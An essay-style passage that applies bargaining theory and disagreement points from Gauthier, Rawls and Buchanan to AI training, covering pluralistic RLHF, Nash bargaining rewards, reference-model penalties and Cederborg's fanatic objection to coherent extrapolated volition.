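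Narveson's proposal does better where everybody loses by fighting. Suppose raids would leave A with 1 unit and B with 4, and a ban on raiding would give them (2, 6). Both gain from the ban. A might hold out for another half unit, since splitting the 3 units gained equally would give (2.5, 5.5), but the two could easily settle on the simpler rule, for the reason Buchanan gives. Hobbes thought that nearly everyone stands to lose by fighting, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. If he was right, most people have a self-interested reason to agree to something like the proviso. Such an agreement would still not protect anyone as weak as the Greens were against the Purples, who had nothing to fear from a fight.

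### Cooperators instead of bargainers

Gauthier later changed his account of rationality. The orthodox theory tells people to maximise their own utility. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his selected writings, *Rational Deliberation*, quotes his later view that this theory is "mistaken" and should be replaced by one based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

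The farmers' prisoner's dilemma shows why Gauthier wanted the change, since two maximisers end up with (2, 6) when they could have had (6, 10). By 2013, he had gone beyond arguing that a disposition to keep agreements benefits whoever has it. He thought it can't be rational for each member of a group to take less than each could get if they acted together. A rational cooperator does her part to produce an optimal outcome, provided she expects the others to do theirs.

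This excludes (2, 6), but every division of the 16 units is optimal, including one that gives A everything. To choose among them, Gauthier uses a principle he calls maximin proportionate gain. It is the 1986 principle under a new name, as Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, points out. Its formula is 1 minus the relative concession. As before, u is what a person gets and b is the most she could get, while m, her cooperative minimum, is what she would have without any of the benefits of cooperation:

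proportionate gain = (u − m) / (b − m)

The principle selects the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. The minimum appears twice in the formula, and the table shows how changing it affects the farmers.

| Cooperative minimum (A, B) | Outcome selected (A, B) | A's proportionate gain | B's proportionate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | (6, 10) | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| (4, 2) | (9, 7) | 5/10 | 5/10 |
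| (0, 0) | (8, 8) | 8/16 | 8/16 |

Both farmers get half of their possible gain in every row, so the formula gives no reason to prefer one minimum to another. The definition of the minimum gives no reason either, because the farmers enjoy no benefits of cooperation whether they work alone or raid each other.

In 1986, as Koons notes, Gauthier measured benefits from a state of nature without coercion. He could defend the same choice in 2013 by saying that rational cooperators treat one another as equals and don't use their power to improve their terms. Such people would not count the proceeds of a raid in the baseline. But A has never agreed to treat B as an equal. If rational cooperators must do so, A can be very good at working out how to get what she wants without being one, and Gauthier has to give her a reason to become one.

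A theory could also divide the joint product without subtracting a baseline. McClennen, in *Rational cooperation*, objects that standard bargaining theory builds cooperation on an account of people who are not cooperating, and he doubts that people who reason this way can realise all their mutual gains. He would choose the most egalitarian of the Pareto-optimal outcomes, which for the two farmers is (8, 8). Both do better than they would alone. But if B could grow 9 units by himself and the joint harvest were still 16, equal shares would leave him worse off than if he had farmed alone. The most equal division he would accept is (7, 9), and we can't work that out without knowing what he could get without an agreement. If B should accept 8 anyway, the reason must be something other than his own advantage.

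Moehler agrees with Gauthier that the orthodox theory cannot justify maximin proportionate gain. He keeps to instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about how best to get what one wants, and tries to justify less with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with theorists who want a contract that would work even if people shared only basic rationality. Such a contract may support only a very basic morality. Moehler divides the gains by a "stabilized" version of Nash's solution, which avoids Gauthier's demanding idea of a cooperator but, like any rule of Nash's type, still needs a disagreement point.

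### Starting from a moral view

Rawls deliberately builds moral content into his starting point instead of trying to derive morality from premises that contain none. His veil of ignorance expresses the view that people are free and equal, and that nobody should get better terms because of advantages that have nothing to do with justice. He says the imaginary choice matters to us because its conditions are "ones that we do in fact accept". Pointing out this moral content is therefore not in itself an objection to his theory.

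If his parties choose no principles, they also have a fallback, a world in which everyone pursues their own interests. But this fallback can't give any of them an advantage. Suppose the farmers would end up with (4, 2) in such a world. Someone who doesn't know whether she is A or B can't use A's skill as a thief to demand a larger share, and the same would be true if the fallback were (0, −4). All the parties have the same information and reason in the same way, so they all make the same choice.

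If the harvest is 16 units however the farmers divide it, Rawls's difference principle gives (8, 8), since any other division leaves someone with less than 8. But suppose B would work less hard for an equal share, so that equal division would shrink the harvest to 12 units, or 6 each, while a larger share for B would keep it at 16 and allow (7, 9). The principle then selects (7, 9), because the worse-off farmer gets 7 instead of 6. Rawls needs more than the veil of ignorance to reach this principle. Behind the veil, a chooser who only wanted the highest expected share would be indifferent between all divisions of a fixed harvest, so he also has to argue that she should give priority to the worst position she might end up in.

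Rawls gives up an answer to someone who rejects morality. Gauthier wanted to explain why anyone should accept a constraint that doesn't depend on her own desires and interests, whereas Rawls asks which principles are fair between people who already accept that they owe each other fair treatment. If A says she knows which farmer she is and sees no reason to pretend otherwise, Rawls can tell her that her attitude is unfair, but not that it is against her interests. Gauthier's argument gives A a reason to stop raiding when cooperation is worth more to her, but no reason to disregard the fact that she would win a fight, so Rawls gives up less than he would if Gauthier had succeeded.

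How much this matters depends partly on what people are like. Some philosophers, including Gerald Gaus, doubt that a contract among purely selfish people is a good guide for people who are not purely selfish. The selfish farmers might spend 2 of their 16 units on inspectors to make sure that neither cheats, which farmers who trusted each other would consider a waste. But Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even a few self-seeking people can lead everyone else to behave as they do. If A cheats while B keeps the agreement, B gets 5 units, less than the 6 he could grow alone, so he may stop cooperating after a bad year or two even if he cares about fairness. Rawls can give B reasons to support laws that would punish A for cheating, but A's only reason to obey them may be the punishment.

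## Where do disagreement points enter when an AI is trained on many people's preferences?

When a developer uses a bargaining rule to train an AI system, the people whose preferences count never meet. The developer estimates what each group wants, calculates an agreement and builds the result into the system. Gauthier had to persuade Farmer A to keep an agreement, but nobody has to persuade these groups to keep theirs. The rule still needs a disagreement point for every group, which the developer has to supply.

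### One reward for everyone

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to continue text, and developers then train it further on human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score. A bigger gap between two scores means a higher chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, the version from before this stage of training. Each response gets only one score, so if annotators disagree because they want different things, the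 method treats their disagreement as noise in the measurement of a single preference.

In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) give an example with three possible responses, X, Y and Z. Half the annotators value X at 1, Z at 0.9 and Y at 0. The other half value Y at 1, Z at 0.9 and X at 0. The annotators split evenly on every pair of responses, so a single reward model trained on their pooled choices scores all three equally. A language model that picks among them at random earns an average reward of about 0.63, although always choosing Z would give every annotator 0.9.

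*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that training on one averaged reward systematically serves minority groups less well, and attributes this to the training objective itself. The study used controlled preference data and groups fixed in advance. This helps isolate the cause, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in the systems people use.

### A reward model for each group

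Zhong and colleagues proposed learning a separate reward for each party, which may be a person or a group, and then bargaining between the rewards. Their method estimates all the rewards together, on the assumption that the parties care about a small number of shared features and differ in how they weigh them. It then subtracts a zero from each party's reward and looks for the policy, or rule for choosing responses, that does best on Nash's product. For two parties, the rule is:

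maximise the average over prompts of (R1 − z1) × (R2 − z2)

Here R1 is the first party's reward for the chosen response and z1 is that party's zero. Zhong and colleagues set the zero at the lowest reward that any response to the prompt would give that party. They subtract a zero so that the result doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's rewards and no party can dominate the others. They chose the minimum because it is easy to compute, and they mention the reward under a reference policy as an alternative.

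In the example, X gives one half of the annotators a gain of 1 and the other half a gain of 0, so its product is 0. The same is true of Y. Z has a product of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so the rule selects Z.

The paper describes a person's zero as either the worst outcome or the least she would accept. These can be very different. Farmer B's worst outcome is losing his harvest and his stored grain, but he has no reason to accept less than the 6 units he can grow alone. A rule that measures gains from the worst outcome guarantees people very little, because almost any response is better than the worst one.

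To allow for errors in the estimated rewards, the method also judges each policy by the least favourable rewards that are still plausible given the data, so it avoids responses that annotators have rarely compared. Zhong and colleagues prove that the policy comes closer to the best possible one as the number of comparisons grows. But "best" here means having the highest product, measured from the zero already chosen, so more data would not correct a wrong choice of zero.

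Zhong and colleagues later revised the paper, retitled it *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, and changed how they set the zero point. The new version averages each party's reward over all prompts and multiplies these averages together, so a party can give way on one prompt in return for getting its way on another. It also replaces the subtracted minimum with a single constant added to everyone's reward, large enough to keep all the rewards positive. The constant cancels out whenever an annotator compares two responses, so the data can't determine what it should be. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies.

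The effect can be large. Suppose a model writes in group A's preferred style for a share p of its responses and in group B's for the rest. A's score is 10p and B's is 5(1 − p). The product is largest at p = 0.5. If we add 5 to both scores, it is largest at p = 0.75, and if we add 10, the model always writes in A's style. As the constant grows, maximising the product gives the same result as maximising the sum, which favours the group whose scores vary more. In a reward model of this kind, a group's scores vary more when its annotators choose more consistently. B would therefore get less because its annotators chose less consistently, which seems a poor reason.

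### Starting from the old model

For a developer, the obvious outcome without an agreement may be the existing model. Suppose A and B now use the same scale, so a policy that writes in A's style with probability p, and in B's style otherwise, scores 10p for A and 10(1 − p) for B. The reference model writes in A's style 60 per cent of the time and in B's 20 per cent, and its other responses are useless to both, so it scores 6 for A and 2 for B.

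If the disagreement point is each group's worst outcome, the Nash solution maximises 10p × 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.5 and a score of 5 for each group. If the disagreement point is the reference model's scores, it maximises (10p − 6) × (8 − 10p). This product is positive only between p = 0.6 and p = 0.8 and is largest halfway between them, at p = 0.7, where the groups score 7 and 3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also p = 0.7, because each group gains 1 point out of a possible 2. The table adds two other cases.

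| Where the zero is | Zero (A, B) | Share in A's style | Result (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's less preferred style | (0, 0) | 0.5 | (5, 5) |
| The reference model | (6, 2) | 0.7 | (7, 3) |
| A reference model with no useless responses | (6, 4) | 0.6 | (6, 4) |
| Each group's worst response, when one possible response offends B | (0, −4) | 0.7 | (7, 3) |

In the second row, both groups do better than before, but A keeps the 4-point lead that the old model gave it. That lead might exist because the earlier annotators mostly shared A's tastes, or because A's style is more common in the text the model first learned from. The formula would give the same result either way. In the third row, any change to the old model that helps one group hurts the other, so a bargain that starts from this model changes nothing, however B's members feel about it.

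These results are a reason to hesitate over the reference model, but with it no group ends up with a worse system than it already had. People who rely on the current system may reasonably care about that. By contrast, a bargain that starts from (0, 0) takes a point away from A.

Measuring from the worst response removes the old model's influence, but it can introduce something like a threat. In the last row, the model could produce a response that A finds useless and scores 0, but that B finds offensive and scores −4. Although nobody proposes using this response, B's gains are now measured from −4, so B seems to have gained a lot already and the rule gives B 3 points instead of 5. A's threat to burn B's stored grain had the same effect in the farmers' case, but here it happens without anyone making a threat.

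B's annotators could win the 2 points back by pretending not to mind the offensive response. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, review research on parties who misreport their preferences to influence the final model. They also warn that methods like Zhong and colleagues' depend strongly on the welfare function the developer chooses. In the table, the welfare function stays the same and only the zero changes.

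### Baselines in recent methods

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, state their disagreement point openly. They study programs that make predictions about people from several groups, not language models, but the difficulty is similar because one program has to serve everyone. For each group, they measure how much a program reduces prediction error compared with a baseline predictor, as a fraction of the most it could reduce the error if it served only that group:

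relative improvement = (baseline error − actual error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

They choose the program whose smallest relative improvement is as large as possible, and show that this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which is also Gauthier's rule.

One of their examples uses a 2018 survey to predict North Dakota workers' incomes from their ages. Age can improve the predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. An existing method minimises the largest shortfall between any group's results and those of its own best predictor. It achieves 82 per cent of the possible improvement for non-white workers but −74 per cent for white workers, meaning that its predictions for white workers are worse than the baseline's. The relative rule gives both groups 57 per cent. Han and colleagues also prove that their rule never leaves a group worse off than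 the baseline does.

The value of this guarantee depends on the baseline, which Han and colleagues describe as a natural default. For incomes, the baseline predicts the average for everyone. If a bank already uses a better predictor, the new program could serve a group worse than the current one does and still meet the guarantee. The baseline may also favour one group. For yes-or-no predictions, Han and colleagues suggest using the overall rate in the population. Suppose nine tenths of loan applicants belong to a group in which 30 per cent default on their loans, and the rest belong to a group in which 70 per cent do. The overall rate is 34 per cent, which is close to the larger group's rate but far from the smaller group's. The smaller group therefore starts further behind because it has fewer members.

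*TriAlign* (2026), a method for training language models to serve different social groups, uses Nash's product to prevent majority groups from dominating. It multiplies the groups' rewards after adding a very small positive number to each for numerical stability. The formula subtracts no disagreement point, so each group's gains are in effect measured from the zero of its reward scale. This works if the zeros mean the same thing for every group. If they don't, the result depends on where each scale's zero was set. In the earlier example, adding 4 to all of B's scores would move the model from p = 0.5 to p = 0.7 without changing B's preferences. Nash subtracted the disagreement point partly to prevent this.

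Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use Nash's product to write statements on which people with different views might agree. They maximise it over probability distributions on complete statements and guarantee that the resulting policy lies in the ex-ante core. Roughly, this means that no subgroup could make all its members better off using only its proportional share of the probability, with the rest counting for nothing. If A and B are equally large, B could use its half to write in its own style and score 5, so the outcome (7, 3) fails the test and (5, 5) passes. A guarantee of this kind therefore also has a baseline, which depends on each group's size and not on how well the old model served it.

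### Bargaining without people

Many engineers use the same formula for another purpose. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a bargaining problem as an optimisation problem with several objectives and a reference point. Under this description, the objectives could be accuracy and brevity, or two tasks that one model has to learn, and need not represent anyone's preferences.

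The best-known method of this kind is Nash-MTL, which Aviv Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once. Training changes a model in small steps, and each task has a gradient, the direction of change that would improve it fastest. The gradients often conflict, so Nash-MTL treats each step as a bargain among the tasks. If the step is d and a task's gradient is g, the task gains approximately g · d, their dot product. The method chooses the direction that maximises the product of all the tasks' gains. If there is no agreement, the model doesn't change, so the disagreement point is a gain of zero for every task.

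*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies Nash-MTL to language models with several reward objectives. At each step, the algorithm chooses weights so that each objective's weight times its gain is about 1. Suppose two objectives have gradients at right angles, one 10 units long and the other 1 unit long. Adding them would produce a step almost entirely in the first direction. Nash-MTL gives them weights of 0.1 and 1, so they contribute equally. This is useful because a gradient's length may reflect only the units used to measure the objective.

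The choice of zero point raises no moral question here, because objectives such as accuracy and brevity can't be treated unfairly. The engineer can judge the method by whether the trained model works well. The same is true of *S2T-RLHF* (2026), which draws on Nash bargaining for credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a response contributed to its score.

But an engineer could run the same algorithms with groups of people in place of tasks, and the choice of zero point would then matter morally. With Nash-MTL, every step would start from the current model. If each step helped both groups equally, training would take them from (6, 2) to (7, 3), the same result as an explicit bargain starting from the reference model.

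In the first phase of the method in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), the objectives compete until training settles at an equilibrium. The second phase takes the errors at that equilibrium as the disagreement point and maximises the product of the improvements on them. This is a sensible way to coordinate a training run, but if the objectives stood for groups of people, it would closely resemble Buchanan's bargain from the natural distribution.

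### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Most training on human feedback uses no bargaining formula, but it does penalise departures from the reference model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Cai and colleagues describe the penalty as a technical measure, meant to keep training stable and to stop the model from losing its ability to follow instructions. It may also work as an unstated baseline, though this is an interpretation of the mathematics and not a claim about what developers intend.

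Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the best policy under the penalty:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The number β controls how far rewards can move the model from its old behaviour. Suppose A and B are equally large and the reward is the average of their scores. A response in either group's style is worth 10 to that group and nothing to the other, so its reward is 5. The useless responses have a reward of 0. Training therefore multiplies the probabilities of both styles by the same factor, so the new model, like the reference model, uses A's style three times as often as B's, however large β is. As β grows, the probability of a useless response approaches 0, and the expected scores approach 7.5 for A and 2.5 for B.

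A's lead is now 5 points, more than the 4 it would keep in an explicit bargain from the reference model. The bargain splits the 2 points of improvement equally, while the penalty splits them 1.5 to 0.5, in proportion to what the groups already had. Esteban and Sákovics expected the same pattern in their example of two siblings.

In this case, the old model influences the result at least as much as a disagreement point would, but it doesn't protect anyone the way a disagreement point does. Suppose A makes up 60 per cent of the annotators, so that the average reward is 6 for A's style and 4 for B's. With β = 1, the new model scores about 9.6 for A and 0.4 for B. B scored 2 under the old model, so B would refuse this outcome in a bargain, but the formula allows it. A smaller β would limit B's loss by keeping the model closer to its old behaviour, but it would also preserve more of the useless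 responses.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) suggests a different way to think about the penalty, describing RLHF as combining two preferences, one expressed by the reward and the other by the reference policy. On this view, the old model is more like an additional party to the agreement than a fallback if the parties fail to agree. This fits the example better, because an additional party can pull the result towards what it prefers without guaranteeing anything to the others.

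Some methods build the penalty into the scores. *Beyond Compromise* (2026), which trains language models on several objectives at once, subtracts the same penalty from each objective's score. If the objectives stood for groups, the penalty would lower every group's score as the model moved away from the reference model, even for a group that the reference model had served badly. B would then appear to lose something from changes that its members wanted. If a developer used these scores in a Nash product, the reference model would still influence the result through the penalty, even if the developer set the zero at each group's worst outcome.

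## What goes wrong if disagreement means that one person, drawn by lot, decides?

A bargain that starts from an existing AI model preserves any advantage the model already gave some groups. A lottery avoids this because, if people can't agree, one person drawn at random decides everything, and everyone has the same chance of being drawn. This baseline entered discussions of AI through a proposal for systems far more capable than a chatbot.

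### What people would want if they knew more

The proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, an AI built this way would do what people alive now would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. Suppose a friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she had seen inside. CEV applies this reasoning to everybody at once. Yudkowsky did not intend it for a first attempt at an advanced AI, because he thought it much too difficult.

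Even with perfect knowledge, people may want different things. If they disagree about something like pizza toppings, the AI should leave them alone. For other conflicts, Arbital does not rely on a majority vote, because a few people who care a lot may deserve to prevail over many who hardly care. Animal rights activists, for example, should not have to seize control of the AI to make sure it protects animals. The entry refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which lets a minority concentrate its influence on the decisions that matter most to it.

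### A parliament that believes in a lottery

Bostrom designed the model for a different problem. In a blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009), he asks what a person should do if she doesn't know which moral theory is correct. He suggests that she imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote.

Under ordinary majority rule, delegates with 51 per cent of the votes would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Their belief in the lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise, and not actually holding one avoids the risk that chance will select an option almost nobody wanted.

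In 2016, the Arbital entry borrowed the model for CEV, with delegates who represent people instead of theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the fullest account of the model and works out how the voting might go. In its example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 think that only human welfare matters and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 believe that eating pork is always wrong. If each group simply voted for its favourite, the pie would have a 40 per cent chance of winning. The other 60 delegates strongly object to that risk, so they have good reason to offer the pie's supporters a deal. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which few delegates would choose first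 but none strongly opposes.

They note that their voting method is mathematically similar to Random Dictator, in which a single voter, picked by chance, gets her way. They dislike the name because the winning vote may be for a compromise that the delegates have already negotiated. Their objection is fair when the talks succeed. But if the talks fail and everyone votes for her own favourite, the imagined lottery gives one voter everything she wants. The delegates therefore bargain from a random-dictator baseline, even though the parliament never holds the lottery.

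Drawing lots looks neutral because everyone has an equal chance of deciding, regardless of wealth or strength. Nobody has to compare how strongly people hold their preferences, or decide which existing arrangements deserve protection. Minorities keep some influence, and Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a "value-neutral crucible" for compromise.

### Disagreement among moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and treat moral theories directly as bargainers. They point out that this is only a metaphor. Theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if negotiations broke down. They consider three kinds of disagreement point: the worst available outcome for each theory, the random dictator, and something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. They find none of them uniquely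 compelling, and say the task is just to choose one that makes the whole approach give satisfactory advice.

A bad choice can give an improbable theory complete control. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the Nash solution in which a theory's probability determines how much its gain counts. If a person gives one theory a probability of 99 per cent and another 1 per cent, the rule is:

maximise (u1 − d1)^0.99 × (u2 − d2)^0.01

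Suppose she is dividing her savings between two charities. Each theory scores 1 if its preferred charity gets everything and 0 if the other does. From a disagreement point of (0, 0), the rule gives 1 per cent of the money to the improbable theory's charity, which seems reasonable. From (−100, 0), it gives that charity all the money. Avoiding disagreement already gains the probable theory 100, and the whole budget would raise that only to 101. The improbable theory gains nothing unless its charity receives money, so the formula favours it despite its tiny weight.

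Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that this result is unsurprising, since the probable theory has a very weak bargaining position, but that this explanation won't satisfy anyone who finds the result objectionable. They tentatively prefer a version of maximising expected moral value, mostly for reasons unrelated to the disagreement point. One reason is that the Nash solution can give different results depending on whether a person considers two decisions separately or together.

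### Cederborg's fanatics

The random-dictator baseline is less extreme than (−100, 0), because the worst outcome is only a possibility. But if that outcome is bad enough, even a small chance of it can change what people will agree to. Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed what this could mean for an AI that used the parliamentary model. He assumed the AI understands everyone perfectly and gives each person a delegate who represents her interests without error. The delegates vote once, on what kind of successor the AI should build.

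A small number of people are fanatics who think that everyone else is a heretic and should suffer as much as possible. They sincerely believe this and are not saying it to get better terms. But they would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.

Suppose the fanatics are 1 per cent of the population, and the heretics score their best outcome at 1, the lesser punishment at −50 and the maximum punishment at −10,000. If there is no deal, the heretics' delegates expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000, which is −99.01. The lesser punishment is better than that, so the delegates agree to vote for it, and it wins almost unanimously. Cederborg argues that the lesser punishment could be almost arbitrarily horrible, as long as the AI could think of something far worse.

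With 1 per cent of the votes, the fanatics could never have won the real count, and the other delegates could have ignored their demand if they had known how the parliament worked. Under Bostrom's trick no lottery is held, but the delegates expect one and still make concessions to avoid it. Cederborg accepts that the example depends on this false belief, but points out that without it, any majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

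This difficulty is less likely to arise in the setting for which Bostrom proposed the model. Someone who is unsure about ethics will rarely take seriously a theory whose main goal is to thwart the other theories' aims as much as possible. But a parliament for all of humanity would represent billions of people, and some of them want others to suffer.

### How much could one per cent take?

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to the Arbital entry in 2023. In his version, the fanatics demand resources in return for doing no harm. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good, compared with having nothing. If the other 99 per cent refuse to make a deal, they expect:

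0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

Having nothing scores 0, so the others would give up everything in exchange for safety. If the fanatics were 0.5 per cent of the population, the others would expect a score of 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 100, or 0.495, from the draw. They would then refuse to give up everything but would still concede about half of what they could have had. If more than 1 person in 101 were a fanatic, they would be willing to concede everything.

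The calculation assumes that the 99 per cent agree with one another, so that each gets her best outcome whichever of them decides. If they want different things, the lottery is worse for them. Suppose they get only 0.5 on average when another of them wins. Fanatics who make up 0.5 per cent of the population would then be enough to bring everyone else's expected value below zero, since 0.995 × 0.5 − 0.005 × 100 is about −0.003.

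These figures are the most that people would concede. How much they would actually concede depends on the bargaining rule and on what else the fanatics want. Suppose the fanatics would be equally happy with all the world's resources or with a 50 per cent chance of Hell for the others, who would otherwise get their best outcome. A 1 per cent chance of Hell is then worth only 2 per cent of the resources to the fanatics. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's weighted rule, they get about 3 per cent of the resources. But if they would trade all the resources for a 2 per cent chance of Hell, the same rule gives them about half. The fanatics therefore get more the more they hate others and the less they care about anything else.

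Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

Refusing to negotiate with the fanatics would not solve the problem, because they would punish the heretics even if nobody were bargaining, just as Farmer A would raid even if nobody paid her to stop.

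### Giving people a say over preferences about them

Cederborg thinks the underlying fault is that people have no meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He imagines an ordinary person, Steve. Billions of others have preferences about what should happen to Steve, and under the parliamentary model their delegates decide which of these the AI acts on. Cederborg proposes that the AI consider a preference about Steve only if it counts as concern for his well-being or if he would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule protects everyone else.

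With this rule, the lottery does much less damage. A fanatic who won could not get Steve punished, because that preference would not count. At worst, she might take all the resources and leave everyone else with nothing. The other 99 per cent would then expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, or 0.99, and would concede no more than 1 per cent of what they could have. Everyone's chance of deciding stays the same, since the rule changes only which preferences count.

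Cederborg's example doesn't establish his much broader conclusion that Steve should oppose any AI that does what a group wants, including one that follows majority votes. Under majority rule, the fanatics would get nothing. Steve would still be at risk from a hostile majority, but the size of that risk depends on what most people want. The random-dictator baseline gives a hostile few an advantage even if everyone else wishes Steve well.

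Like Gauthier's Lockean proviso, Cederborg's rule prevents people from getting better terms because they are willing to hurt others. The proviso restricts what people may do before they bargain, whereas Cederborg's rule restricts which preferences may enter the bargain. Cederborg doesn't mention Gauthier, so this comparison is an interpretation.

Gauthier's proviso and Cederborg's rule can lead to different verdicts on the same fanatic. Gauthier compares her situation with one in which Steve is absent, so the proviso lets her punish him if she would have been just as content had he never existed. Cederborg's rule disregards her wish to punish him even in that case.

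Gauthier would not normally need the proviso for this, because his assumption of mutual unconcern already removes hatred from the bargain. But it also removes a father's wish for his daughter to do well. Cederborg's rule keeps the father's wish and discards the fanatic's. Most people would want an AI to distinguish between them, but doing so depends on a moral judgement about which attitudes towards other people deserve weight.

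Applying the rule takes further judgement. A fanatic might say that punishing Steve will save his soul, and that she is therefore concerned for his well-being. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the rule would exclude this. A vegan's case is less clear, because her wish that animals should not suffer seems to be about animals, while her wish that Steve should stop eating meat seems to be about Steve. Even if her wish about Steve doesn't count without his approval, the designers still have to decide whether the AI may take away his meat to satisfy her wish about animals.

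### Not wrong from every point of view

Cederborg's argument against the parliamentary design is meant for people like Steve, who have a great deal to lose and could support a different design. He does not claim that the design is objectively bad. In his examples, a man called Bob, who hates all humans and wants as many as possible to suffer, would see nothing wrong with a procedure that gives people like him extra power. Another man, Dave, would find the objection irrelevant because he wants somebody to launch a powerful AI soon and doesn't care which one.

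His argument resembles a contractarian one in that it gives nearly everyone a self-interested reason to want the repair, without requiring them to accept a moral theory first. But it gives Bob and the fanatics no reason to accept the repair, which disregards what they want most.

### Would the fanatics really matter?

People with such preferences may be very rare, but their rarity protects the others only if there is a limit to how bad the worst outcome can be. If one person in 10,000 is a fanatic and Hell is still 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good, the others expect about 0.99 without a deal and have little reason to make concessions. But if Hell is 10,000 times as bad, they expect 0.9999 − 1, slightly below zero, so they would again give up everything. If the worst outcome were only as bad as the best is good, even fanatics who made up 1 per cent of the population would have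 little influence, because the others would expect 0.98. Nobody knows what the ratio would be when an advanced AI could devise the outcomes.

Another reply is that the hatred might not survive reflection. CEV counts what people would want if they knew more, not what they say they want now. The Arbital entry imagines someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but might change his mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Many people who think heretics deserve torture may hold beliefs about God that they would give up if they knew more. This reply is serious because Cederborg assumes, without arguing for it, that his fanatics' convictions would survive. But knowledge corrects only preferences that depend on mistakes, and someone may want others to suffer without being mistaken about any fact.

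The designers could define reflection so that no cruel preference survives it, but that would put a moral judgement into the definition. The Arbital entry concedes that terms such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem value-laden.

A more direct solution is to give the fanatics no delegates. The other 99 per cent have a self-interested reason to support this, since it makes them safer. However, self-interest would also justify excluding many harmless people. If 60 per cent of the population want one use of the world's resources and 40 per cent want another, the larger group would gain by excluding the smaller one. To justify excluding the fanatics but not the 40 per cent, the designers need a reason that doesn't depend on what the larger group would gain.

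A wish to harm people would not be enough reason to exclude the fanatics, because in a sense anyone who wants murderers to go to prison has that wish too. The designers would have to decide when someone may legitimately want another person to suffer a loss, and how strong or settled a wish must be to disqualify her. Yudkowsky included everyone partly to avoid such disputes. People who disagree about morality may find it easier to agree on consulting all of humanity than on any shorter list.

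Excluding fanatics would also leave nobody to represent their interest in food, safety or their children's future. Cederborg's rule does less to them, because it ignores their wish to hurt others but still counts their other interests. It still relies on the judgement that a wish to make someone suffer should win no concessions, however sincere or intense it is. The designers can protect people from those who want to hurt them only by making such a judgement. Giving everyone an equal chance looked neutral because it seemed to spare the designers from judging what people want.

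## Is any starting point for AI morally neutral?

Designers might still avoid such judgements by starting from something other than a lottery. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the designer must choose what each party falls back on, but usually does so implicitly. A designer who chose explicitly could use the present state of the world, the boundaries that protect people from one another, what each party could secure by force, or equal shares.

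Suppose two countries, North and South, have 30 and 10 units of wealth, and an AI they build together would raise the total to 100. If they can divide the total freely and they split the gain equally, North gets 50 plus half the difference between its fallback and South's. The same formula applied to the farmers' harvest.

### The present state of the world

An AI that starts from the present may act only if nobody ends up worse off than they would have been without it. Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. North and South would bargain from (30, 10) and reach (60, 40).

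To use this baseline, the designers have to find out what people have, but they need no theory of what people deserve. It favors people who already have a lot. Suppose 10 of North's units come from a mining province that its army took from South. If South still had the province, each country would start with 20 units and reach 50, so the conquest is still worth 10 units to North once the AI arrives. Buchanan would leave this alone, and there are reasons to do so. People have planned their lives around what they hold, and designers who corrected one old injustice would have to decide how many others to correct. But the first reason is itself a view about what people are entitled to expect.

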